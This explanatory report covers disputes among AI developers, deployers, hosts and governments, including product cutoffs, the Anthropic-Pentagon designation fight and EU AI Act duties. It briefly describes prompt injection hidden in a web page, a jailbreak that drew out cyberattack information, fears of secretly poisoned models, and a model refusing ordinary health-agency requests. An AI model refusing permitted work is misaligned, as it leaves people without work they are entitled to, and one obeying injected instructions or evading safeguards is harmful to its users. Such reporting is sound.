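Microsoft gives closer scrutiny to "Sensitive Uses", which are products that could seriously injure someone, restrict people's human rights, or affect their legal status or chances in life. The company reviewed more than 450 such cases in the same year, and over 30% involved AI agents or similar autonomous features. The section gives no figure for how many releases the reviewers refused or delayed, so it is hard to tell how often a review changes anything.

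Microsoft gave this closer review to Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings for office workers. Testers looked for ways to trick it, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page it might read. The product team made Cowork ask for permission before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already agreed. Microsoft released Cowork to an early-access programme in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June.

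Reviews like this examine the product, while the framework covers the model underneath and whether it could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or carry out major cyberattacks, do expert work such as AI research without supervision, escape human control, or manipulate people on a large scale. Microsoft first gives the model difficult tests of general skills such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If the model does well enough, specialists test it for the dangerous abilities and rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical. A model with a high or critical rating needs more safeguards, and Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot bring the risk down to medium.

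Microsoft's executives or their delegates make the final decision. They receive the test results with a recommendation, and must be satisfied that the benefits of release outweigh the remaining risk. No other company takes part in this decision, whereas the DSB involved people from outside Microsoft.

It is less clear whether the framework applies to another company's model. Microsoft assesses "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", and names the EU AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York. Read literally, that wording could include the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, since these laws are about such models.

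Judging by the rest of the document, however, an unmodified OpenAI or Anthropic model probably falls outside the framework. Microsoft describes the framework as a check on "Microsoft's most advanced AI models", and in an appendix as governing "first party frontier model development". It also requires tests during a model's initial training, which Microsoft can hardly run on a model that Anthropic is training. And it has a separate rule for third-party models that Microsoft fine-tunes substantially. That rule would be mostly pointless if the framework already covered those models before fine-tuning.

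Fine-tuning counts as substantial if it uses more than a third as much computing as the original training, the same fraction that appears in EU guidance. Fine-tuning rarely comes close to that threshold. If a model took 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, Microsoft would have to use more than 3.3 × 10^25 operations to change it, and a company that wants a model to write better code for its own product normally needs a tiny fraction of that.

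When Microsoft doesn't know how much computing went into a third-party model, it assumes 10^25 operations, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. For the model in this example, the threshold would be ten times lower if Microsoft didn't know the true figure. Even so, Raptor mini, the OpenAI model that Microsoft fine-tuned for GitHub Copilot, is unlikely to have reached the threshold.

| Model | Does the framework apply? | What else Microsoft checks |
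|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own model, if a frontier AI law covers it | Yes | The product built on it |
| OpenAI model that Microsoft has fine-tuned substantially | Yes | The product built on it |
| OpenAI model that Microsoft has fine-tuned lightly | Probably not | The product built on it |
| Unmodified OpenAI or Anthropic model in Microsoft's Copilot | Probably not | The product built on it |
| Unmodified Claude model that a customer gets through Foundry | Probably not | Microsoft has not evaluated Anthropic's models there and tells customers to run their own tests |

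Leaving the most serious tests to the developer, which knows the model best, is reasonable for a finished model. It works less well for an early version of a model still in development, like the one Microsoft got from OpenAI and used in India. A developer's safety results apply to the version it tested, so a deployer that takes an earlier copy, with weaker refusals or none, may learn very little from the results for the finished model.

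Microsoft would probably find it harder today to argue that a small live test was not a release. It treats early-access programmes as part of the release process, and it reviewed the health version of Copilot before offering it to a limited group of American adults. If the Bing team wanted to try an unreleased OpenAI model on users in India next month, the plan would most likely go to Microsoft's own reviewers under the company's published rules. OpenAI might also have to agree, depending on a contract that neither company has published.

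## When else has one firm overruled the other?

In India, Microsoft went ahead without a review it had agreed on with OpenAI. In most other public cases, a developer or host has instead overruled a customer by cutting it off or threatening to. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough evidence to compare.

### A talking bear

FoloToy, a Singapore company, sold a teddy bear called Kumma that talked to children using GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. In 2025, researchers from the consumer group PIRG tested the bear and three other toys. Kumma told them where to find knives. When they brought up "kink", it went into detail and asked about their sexual preferences, AFP reported.

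OpenAI had told PIRG by 14 November that it had suspended FoloToy, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). OpenAI's rules forbid any use that would "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old". FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma. It then paused sales of all its toys and began a safety audit, Futurism reported.

OpenAI acted quickly and for safety reasons, but it apparently needed a consumer group to find the problem. It had said that it monitors for such violations, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. A toy may be hard to spot in API traffic, because much of what the bear said would have been acceptable in a product for adults. OpenAI had to know that the product was a toy to recognize the violation, and in 2022 it had stopped reviewing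 ordinary apps before they launched.

OpenAI probably lost very little by suspending FoloToy. It was also entering a partnership with Mattel, one of the world's largest toymakers, and would not have wanted parents to associate its models with Kumma.

The bear later went back on sale. AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, it now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, although FoloToy still advertised an OpenAI model as well. Whichever model is inside, OpenAI could withhold its own models from the bear but could not stop its sale.

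### Two coding tools with new owners

In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a coding tool that offered Claude alongside other models, for reasons unrelated to safety. The cut followed reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained of the short notice and said Windsurf had wanted to pay for full capacity.

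Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained publicly that supplying Claude to a company OpenAI was about to own would be "odd". Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). The shortage was probably real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose to take capacity from Windsurf in particular.

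Windsurf still had some Claude capacity through other hosts, but not enough for all its users. Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* reports that Windsurf removed direct access to the affected models for free and trial users and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) noted that Windsurf was still independent, as far as the public knew. Anthropic had cut Windsurf off over an acquisition that OpenAI never completed.

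Cursor, a rival coding tool, had much more warning because its contract with OpenAI covered a change of ownership, giving OpenAI a limited time afterwards to cancel. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker on 14 August 2026. SpaceX had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, earlier that year, so Cursor now belonged to one of OpenAI's competitors.

OpenAI gave Cursor notice on 28 August and proposed to stop supplying models on 12 November, 76 days later. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, this was the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor could keep its existing OpenAI models until the November date but would get no new ones.

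OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would obey its terms of service, and cited two earlier breaches. After Musk bought Twitter, the company had broken a contract with OpenAI. Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The violation was distillation, or training one model on another's outputs.

Musk's admission makes the distrust easy to understand, but distillation by a competitor mainly threatens OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI's safety argument was more general. It wrote that more capable AI gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra, its next model. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor's own team of anything, and praised them.

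The contract may also have forced OpenAI to decide early. If OpenAI had waited a year to see how SpaceX behaved, it would have lost its right to cancel over the sale.

Musk replied, "I couldn't care less." Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, said the company was talking to OpenAI. Within hours, Anthropic said it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Shah and Kalia's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. A year earlier, Anthropic had refused to keep fully supplying a coding tool that a competitor might buy. SpaceX is also a competitor, but Anthropic apparently treated Cursor differently because SpaceX is a partner too.

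OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on 12 November. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and adds the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the deal includes stronger protections around how OpenAI's models and their outputs can be used. OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies' teams.

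The threat may have worked, and OpenAI got the protections it had wanted in August. Or OpenAI may have backed down because developers could have switched to Claude without leaving the editor. Both could be partly true. The terms of the new agreement would help us judge, but the companies have only outlined them.

Even if the cutoff had been completed, Constantin notes, developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by entering their own API keys, the codes that link requests to a customer's account, and paying standard prices. Each developer would then have dealt with OpenAI directly. If OpenAI was worried that SpaceX would train on the outputs, the cutoff might not have prevented that, because the outputs would still have appeared in SpaceX's software and the editor might have stored them.

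### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

No published term lets Amazon stop an Anthropic release, but in June 2026 it helped to stop one anyway.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon's researchers found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got past the model's safeguards and produced information useful in a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else.

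Other technology executives also warned the administration, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The government then ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, including, according to DW, those employed by Anthropic. The shutdown followed on 12 June.

Deployers had no part in the decision. GitHub (2026) added Fable to Copilot on launch day, suspended it three days later and apologised to customers. The older Claude models remained available in Copilot.

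It is unclear whether Amazon meant to overrule Anthropic. Jassy may only have wanted to report a danger, and Amazon lost its own sales of Fable when the model went offline. The administration reportedly had other worries, including unauthorised access from China. Fortune could not establish whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

The firms also disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and said the researchers had found security holes by asking what any defender would ask. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes Moussouris as saying that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report. Her review was not fully independent, because Anthropic had chosen to share the report with her.

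The objection is still a good one, because a safeguard that stops an attacker from asking a model to find the weak point in a program will often stop a bank's security team from doing the same. But Anthropic had spent months telling people that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, so it was in a poor position to describe a way around the safeguards as routine.

Amazon might have been able to drop Fable from Bedrock, depending on its contract, but customers could still have bought the model from Anthropic or another cloud. Amazon's warning contributed to a worldwide shutdown, which Amazon could not have ordered as a host. The White House acted as a regulator, unlike the Pentagon, which was Anthropic's customer in their dispute.

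### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

A host can also enforce its own rules against a customer. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The Guardian had investigated with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. According to Amnesty International, the system collected, stored, replayed and analysed millions of civilian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank.

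Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services, including cloud storage and AI services, for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He claimed only the authority that any company has: "Like every company, we decide what products and services to offer to our customers."

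By then the recordings were probably gone from the Dutch data centre that had held them. The unit appears to have moved them within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to extracts from The Guardian published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Lawfare reports that Israeli military officials told local media that they had backed up the data before the cutoff and that their operations had suffered no damage. Those officials had a reason to play down the effect, but their account fits what The Guardian's sources said.

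Microsoft withdrew particular services from one unit of the ministry but went on supplying the ministry with other products, including some for security and military purposes.

### What decided each outcome

| Case | Access | What happened | Main reason | Speed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoloToy, 2025 | OpenAI's API | OpenAI suspended FoloToy | Child safety | Fast, once PIRG had raised it | The bear reportedly moved to a ByteDance platform |
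| Windsurf, 2025 | Anthropic's API and other hosts | Anthropic cut most direct capacity | Commercial | Little notice | Windsurf rationed Claude and promoted Gemini |
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft disabled some services | Human rights | Seven weeks after the article | The unit had apparently moved its data already |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Anthropic's API and several clouds | Amazon's warning helped to prompt a government order | Cybersecurity | One day after Jassy's call | Fable went offline for everyone, and later returned |
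| Cursor, 2026 | Custom contract with OpenAI | OpenAI gave notice, then reversed it | Distrust of the new owner | 76 days' notice, then an extension | New agreement with added protections |

The India case differed in large part because Microsoft had GPT-4's weights on its own machines, while FoloToy and Windsurf had to send every request to another company's machines.

A firm that cuts off a customer can't take back what the customer already has. Unit 8200 could copy its recordings to another cloud, and xAI kept the models it had trained on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI can bargain with SpaceX over how future outputs are used, but it cannot remove whatever Grok has already learned from past ones.

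Outside exposure mattered most in the FoloToy and Unit 8200 cases. OpenAI and Microsoft each acted after outsiders published evidence of harm, and neither is known to have planned to act before then. OpenAI's traffic and Microsoft's billing records may have contained warning signs, but a firm with a huge number of customers won't examine many of them closely without a complaint.

How fast a firm acted and how much notice it gave had little to do with the danger to people. Windsurf lost its capacity almost at once over a commercial matter, while Microsoft took seven weeks to act on newspaper reports of mass surveillance. Microsoft had a reason to go slowly, since the reports could have been wrong and the customer deserved a proper investigation. It could have frozen the storage in the meantime, but that would have punished the customer for something Microsoft had not yet confirmed.

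Commercial dependence probably helps explain why OpenAI made a new deal over Cursor and not with FoloToy. OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years, and many developers used its models there. FoloToy, a small toymaker, mattered much less. But FoloToy had put children at risk, while Cursor had only changed owners, so comparing the two cases doesn't show how much size mattered. None of these five cases shows how a developer responds to a serious safety breach by one of its largest deployers, which would be a better test.

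A developer also has less power over a customer that can switch to another supplier. FoloToy could turn to Coze, Windsurf to Gemini and Cursor to Claude, and Unit 8200 reportedly had Amazon in mind. Almost any recent model will do for a product like a talking bear, so a developer that withdraws its model mostly changes which company supplies the next one. Withdrawal has more effect when the model can do something its competitors can't. In June 2026, GitHub's customers still had older Claude models, but anyone who needed Fable's particular abilities had to wait.

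### Disputes that never become public

These cases are weak evidence of how often one firm overrules another, because most disagreements leave no public record. A deployer that fixes its product after a warning email has no reason to announce it, and a developer that postpones a model because its biggest customer objected has even less reason to. Companies also turn each other down before signing anything, and those refusals stay private.

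Windsurf told the public that it was losing Claude because its users would have noticed and asked why. OpenAI explained the Cursor decision in a blog post for much the same reason. But when Microsoft kept Fable 5 from its own employees over Anthropic's data retention rule, people learned of it through a report in The Verge, according to The Free Press Journal.

The public record is probably least complete on deployers that break a developer's rules, because they have every reason to keep quiet. Musk made his admission about xAI in a lawsuit over something else, and OpenAI insiders revealed the India test. A company with no famous founder and no pending lawsuit could train on OpenAI's outputs for years without being asked about it in court.

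## Can a government customer override the developer's limits?

In the winter of 2025–26, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to remove two limits from its terms for using Claude. When Anthropic refused, the department declared the company a national security risk, a label that also affected contractors that build on Claude. Two courts have since issued conflicting rulings on the label.

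### How Claude reached the military

Most military users got Claude through another company. In November 2024, Anthropic, Amazon and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and spy agencies, announced that they would offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. Claude would run inside Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud for secret data. This made Palantir the deployer and Amazon the host, and the Pentagon did not need to deal with Anthropic directly.

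From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, again through partners. The fullest public account of the arrangement is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in a lawsuit that Anthropic later brought in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The partners accepted a looser usage policy than ordinary customers do. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly the use of weapons that pick and attack targets without a human decision.

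Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two bans. Once a Claude Gov model was running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Monitoring software scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores. The Pentagon could have broken either ban in secret, and Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak or from a contractor who mentioned it.

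The model's training still affected what it would do. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this. A refusal during a battle would be far more serious, and the fear of one later helped the government in court.

The Pentagon did not treat the two bans as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received similar awards.

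### Two refusals

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an internal site that offers commercial AI models to Pentagon staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

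Anthropic had different reasons for its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. On autonomous weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. This left open the possibility that a later model would qualify. On surveillance, it argued that existing law did not account for what AI can do. For example, an agency can often buy records of people's movements from data brokers. Human analysts could never read them all, but a model could use them to profile everyone in a city, and a promise to obey the law might not prevent that.

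Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, began trading emails and draft wording in December. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo telling officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which left Michael less room to compromise.

The Pentagon also said it did not want to do what Anthropic was forbidding. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Taken at face value, this meant the Pentagon would have lost little by accepting the bans, but it objected to a company having any say in the matter. Anthropic presumably did not want its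 limits to depend on what government lawyers considered lawful.

Michael later cited two incidents as evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either ban. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation.

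Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it. If the reports are right, Anthropic had to ask its deployer what its model was doing, and the question was reported to the Pentagon as a sign of disloyalty.

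Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of the model. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the limits. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

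### What the designation did to contractors

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have forced them to stop hosting Claude for any customer and barred Amazon and Google from continuing to invest in Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such an order.

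The formal designation that followed in March was narrower and concerned the Pentagon's own purchases. The department's chief information officer then told Pentagon offices in a memo to remove Claude from their systems within 180 days and to write the ban into all current and future contracts with defence companies.

This works like a flow-down clause in reverse, because the customer used deployers to put pressure on the developer.

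Suppose a contractor sells the Army a program that plans truck routes and uses Claude to write daily summaries. The contractor has to replace Claude or lose the contract. Maintaining two versions is expensive, so it may replace Claude for its civilian customers too. The formal rules exempt equipment incidental to a contract, so they probably didn't cover a contractor that used Claude only in its own payroll office, but Hegseth's post did. Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce the post quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

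Some of this happened before Lin suspended the measures in late March. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the dispute. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on products that Claude had helped to make. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50–100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. Anthropic had reason to estimate high because it was suing over its losses, but the government did not rebut the figures.

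Palantir would reportedly have to rebuild workflows made with Claude in its Maven system, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and find targets. In June, Michael said the Pentagon was about two-thirds of the way through its move to other suppliers, MeriTalk reported. OpenAI's and Google's models were replacing Claude on classified networks.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018. Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts.

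| | Designation under the 2010 law | Designation under the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco (Judge Lin) | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Suspended on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

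Lin's March injunction also suspended Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans. It restored the situation as it stood before 27 February but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

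Lin's August ruling rests partly on the First Amendment. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not accept this, partly because the Pentagon had worked under the two bans for two years and raised no supply chain concern until the dispute reached the newspapers. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

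Under the Fifth Amendment, the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and let the company answer before acting. In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Given the chance, Anthropic could have shown that this was technically impossible, and the government eventually stopped claiming otherwise.

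The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. The worry is reasonable, because hidden behaviour is hard to find by testing, but it applies to every developer. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model and decides whether to install it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

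Lin also held that the designation did not fit the 2010 law, which concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a military system, because a supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not a saboteur. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. Nobody explained to Congress why milder measures would not work, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence. Anthropic lost its argument that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and it lost some of its claims against particular agencies.

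About a week after the ruling, Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. This was legally correct, because Lin had struck down only the designation under the 2010 law, and the Pentagon had reaffirmed the other designation in June.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude by the department or its contractors was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down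 unexpectedly" during military operations.

A model can refuse an order because of its training, so that danger exists even without a secret off switch. Anthropic's stance also gave officials some reason to expect the company to train similar limits into later models. But other companies also train their models to refuse some requests. The danger is therefore a good reason to test every model thoroughly before relying on it in combat, and a weaker reason to exclude one supplier.

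The 2010 law refers to an adversary, while the 2018 law refers to "any person" who might manipulate a system, and this difference may explain part of the disagreement. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's records described the threats it had in mind.

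Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a risk, but the summary is probably missing the word "not", since the argument as written would have been a reason to side with the majority.

By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it would. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the government. Unless the court has acted since, the Pentagon can still bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. Lin's ruling prevents the government from enforcing Trump's ban at other agencies, or Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic that are unrelated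 to their Pentagon work.

Neither court ruled that the Pentagon must buy Claude with Anthropic's limits attached. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may stop using Claude and choose another supplier, as long as it does so lawfully. The courts did not decide whether the government can force a developer to supply a model without limits, because Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

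### What the rivals agreed to

Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said it still barred the Pentagon from using its models for domestic mass surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

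The parts of the contract that OpenAI published in February mostly tied these limits to existing law and Pentagon policy. The limit on autonomous weapons, for example, applied only where those rules already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI announced an added clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. That clause addresses much of Anthropic's concerns.

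| Developer | Accepted all lawful uses? | Limits | Technical control | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | None once Claude is installed | Court record |
| OpenAI | Yes | Three stated limits, partly tied to existing law | Cloud only, with OpenAI's own filters and cleared staff | OpenAI's account |
| Google | Yes | States that the system is not meant for mass surveillance at home, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight | Must help adjust filters if the government asks | Press reports |
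| xAI | Yes | None published | Not published | Press reports |

Google's reported terms, from April 2026, also give it no right to veto lawful military decisions. If the reports are accurate, Google has a statement of what its models are for but very little power to enforce it.

OpenAI relies on running the system itself, as well as on the contract, to enforce its limits. It said it would supply its models only through the cloud, not install them on equipment such as drones, and use its own classifiers to check how the Pentagon used them. Anthropic had nothing comparable. In a leaked staff memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He had just lost a customer to OpenAI, but the criticism has some merit, because a request to summarise someone's phone records looks much the same to a classifier whether it comes from a lawful investigation or from a programme that does this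 to millions of people.

OpenAI's arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May the government told the appeals court it could not rely on a company that might cut off its service at any time over its "ideological" views. If OpenAI describes its own deal accurately, it can interrupt the Pentagon's work much more easily than Anthropic could. Unpublished terms may prevent OpenAI from doing so. If they don't, the Pentagon seems to have cared more about which company it trusted than about who could switch off a model.

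### Should a vendor be able to refuse?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. His accusation raises a serious argument about democracy. Congress and the president decide what the military may do, courts can review it, and voters can remove the politicians responsible, but nobody elected Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, and if all of them adopted the same bans, they would be setting defence policy for the whole country.

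Suppose a swarm of drones attacks a warship at night, and a system built on Claude could assign the ship's interceptors faster than the crew can. The drones carry no people, so this may not count as lethal autonomous warfare, but a contractor's lawyer might hesitate, and the captain has no time to consult the developer. A developer can also change its limits between contracts, as developers often do with their ordinary usage policies. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses of it.

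Anthropic answers that refusing to sell something is different from giving orders. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He also told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowing how "these particular models behave", including how they fail. A helicopter maker that knows its aircraft cannot fly safely in a sandstorm should say so, and should be free to turn down a contract that requires such flights.

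The helicopter comparison works for autonomous weapons but not for surveillance. Claude might be very good at surveillance, which is partly why Anthropic objects. The company is making a moral and political judgment that current law allows too much surveillance. It may act on that judgment by refusing to take part, as a printer may decline to print a pamphlet. It has no right to stop the government from using another supplier, and did not claim one.

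The democratic argument is therefore a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, which Anthropic never disputed, but it does not explain why a defence contractor should stop using Claude for its payroll. Punishing a company that speaks up also puts the military at risk, because the next developer that finds a dangerous flaw in its model may keep quiet about it.

A refusal comes much closer to a veto when no other model can do the job. The Pentagon had alternatives to Claude in early 2026, though it was still replacing Claude in June. It may have had fewer for Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, which is unusually good at finding security holes. In April, during the dispute, news reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. If one developer gets far enough ahead of the others, a future defense secretary may well carry out Hegseth's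 threat to use the Defense Production Act.

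## What does regulation require of each firm?

A government can regulate every AI firm in its market, not only its own suppliers. The European Union, California, New York and Colorado have passed laws that assign duties to firms that develop AI models or build products on them. These laws mostly determine which firm has to test, document and report. None of them requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, and none establishes who prevails when a developer and a deployer disagree about a release.

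### Roles and dates in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets out three main roles. The provider of a general-purpose model develops the model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider of an AI system does the same for a product, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, which may run on another firm's model. A deployer, in the Act's narrower sense, is an organisation that uses a system in its work, such as the bank whose programmers use GitHub Copilot.

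The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the changes took effect on 27 July.

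The amendments did not change the dates for models but postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and for AI in regulated products such as lifts, from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A model developer already answers to the Commission, while a company that sells hiring software built on the same model has another year before most of its duties begin.

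The Commission's strongest power over a release is to ask a model provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine a provider that refuses. This works well for a model that runs only on its developer's machines, but it would be much less effective for Kimi, because Moonshot cannot control the copies that GitHub and others run.

### What a developer owes the firms that build on its model

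Article 53 of the Act requires a model provider to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must be good enough for them to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its usage policy, its architecture, the size and format of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The Act's preamble explains that many products may depend on one model, and that the firms making those products need to understand it.

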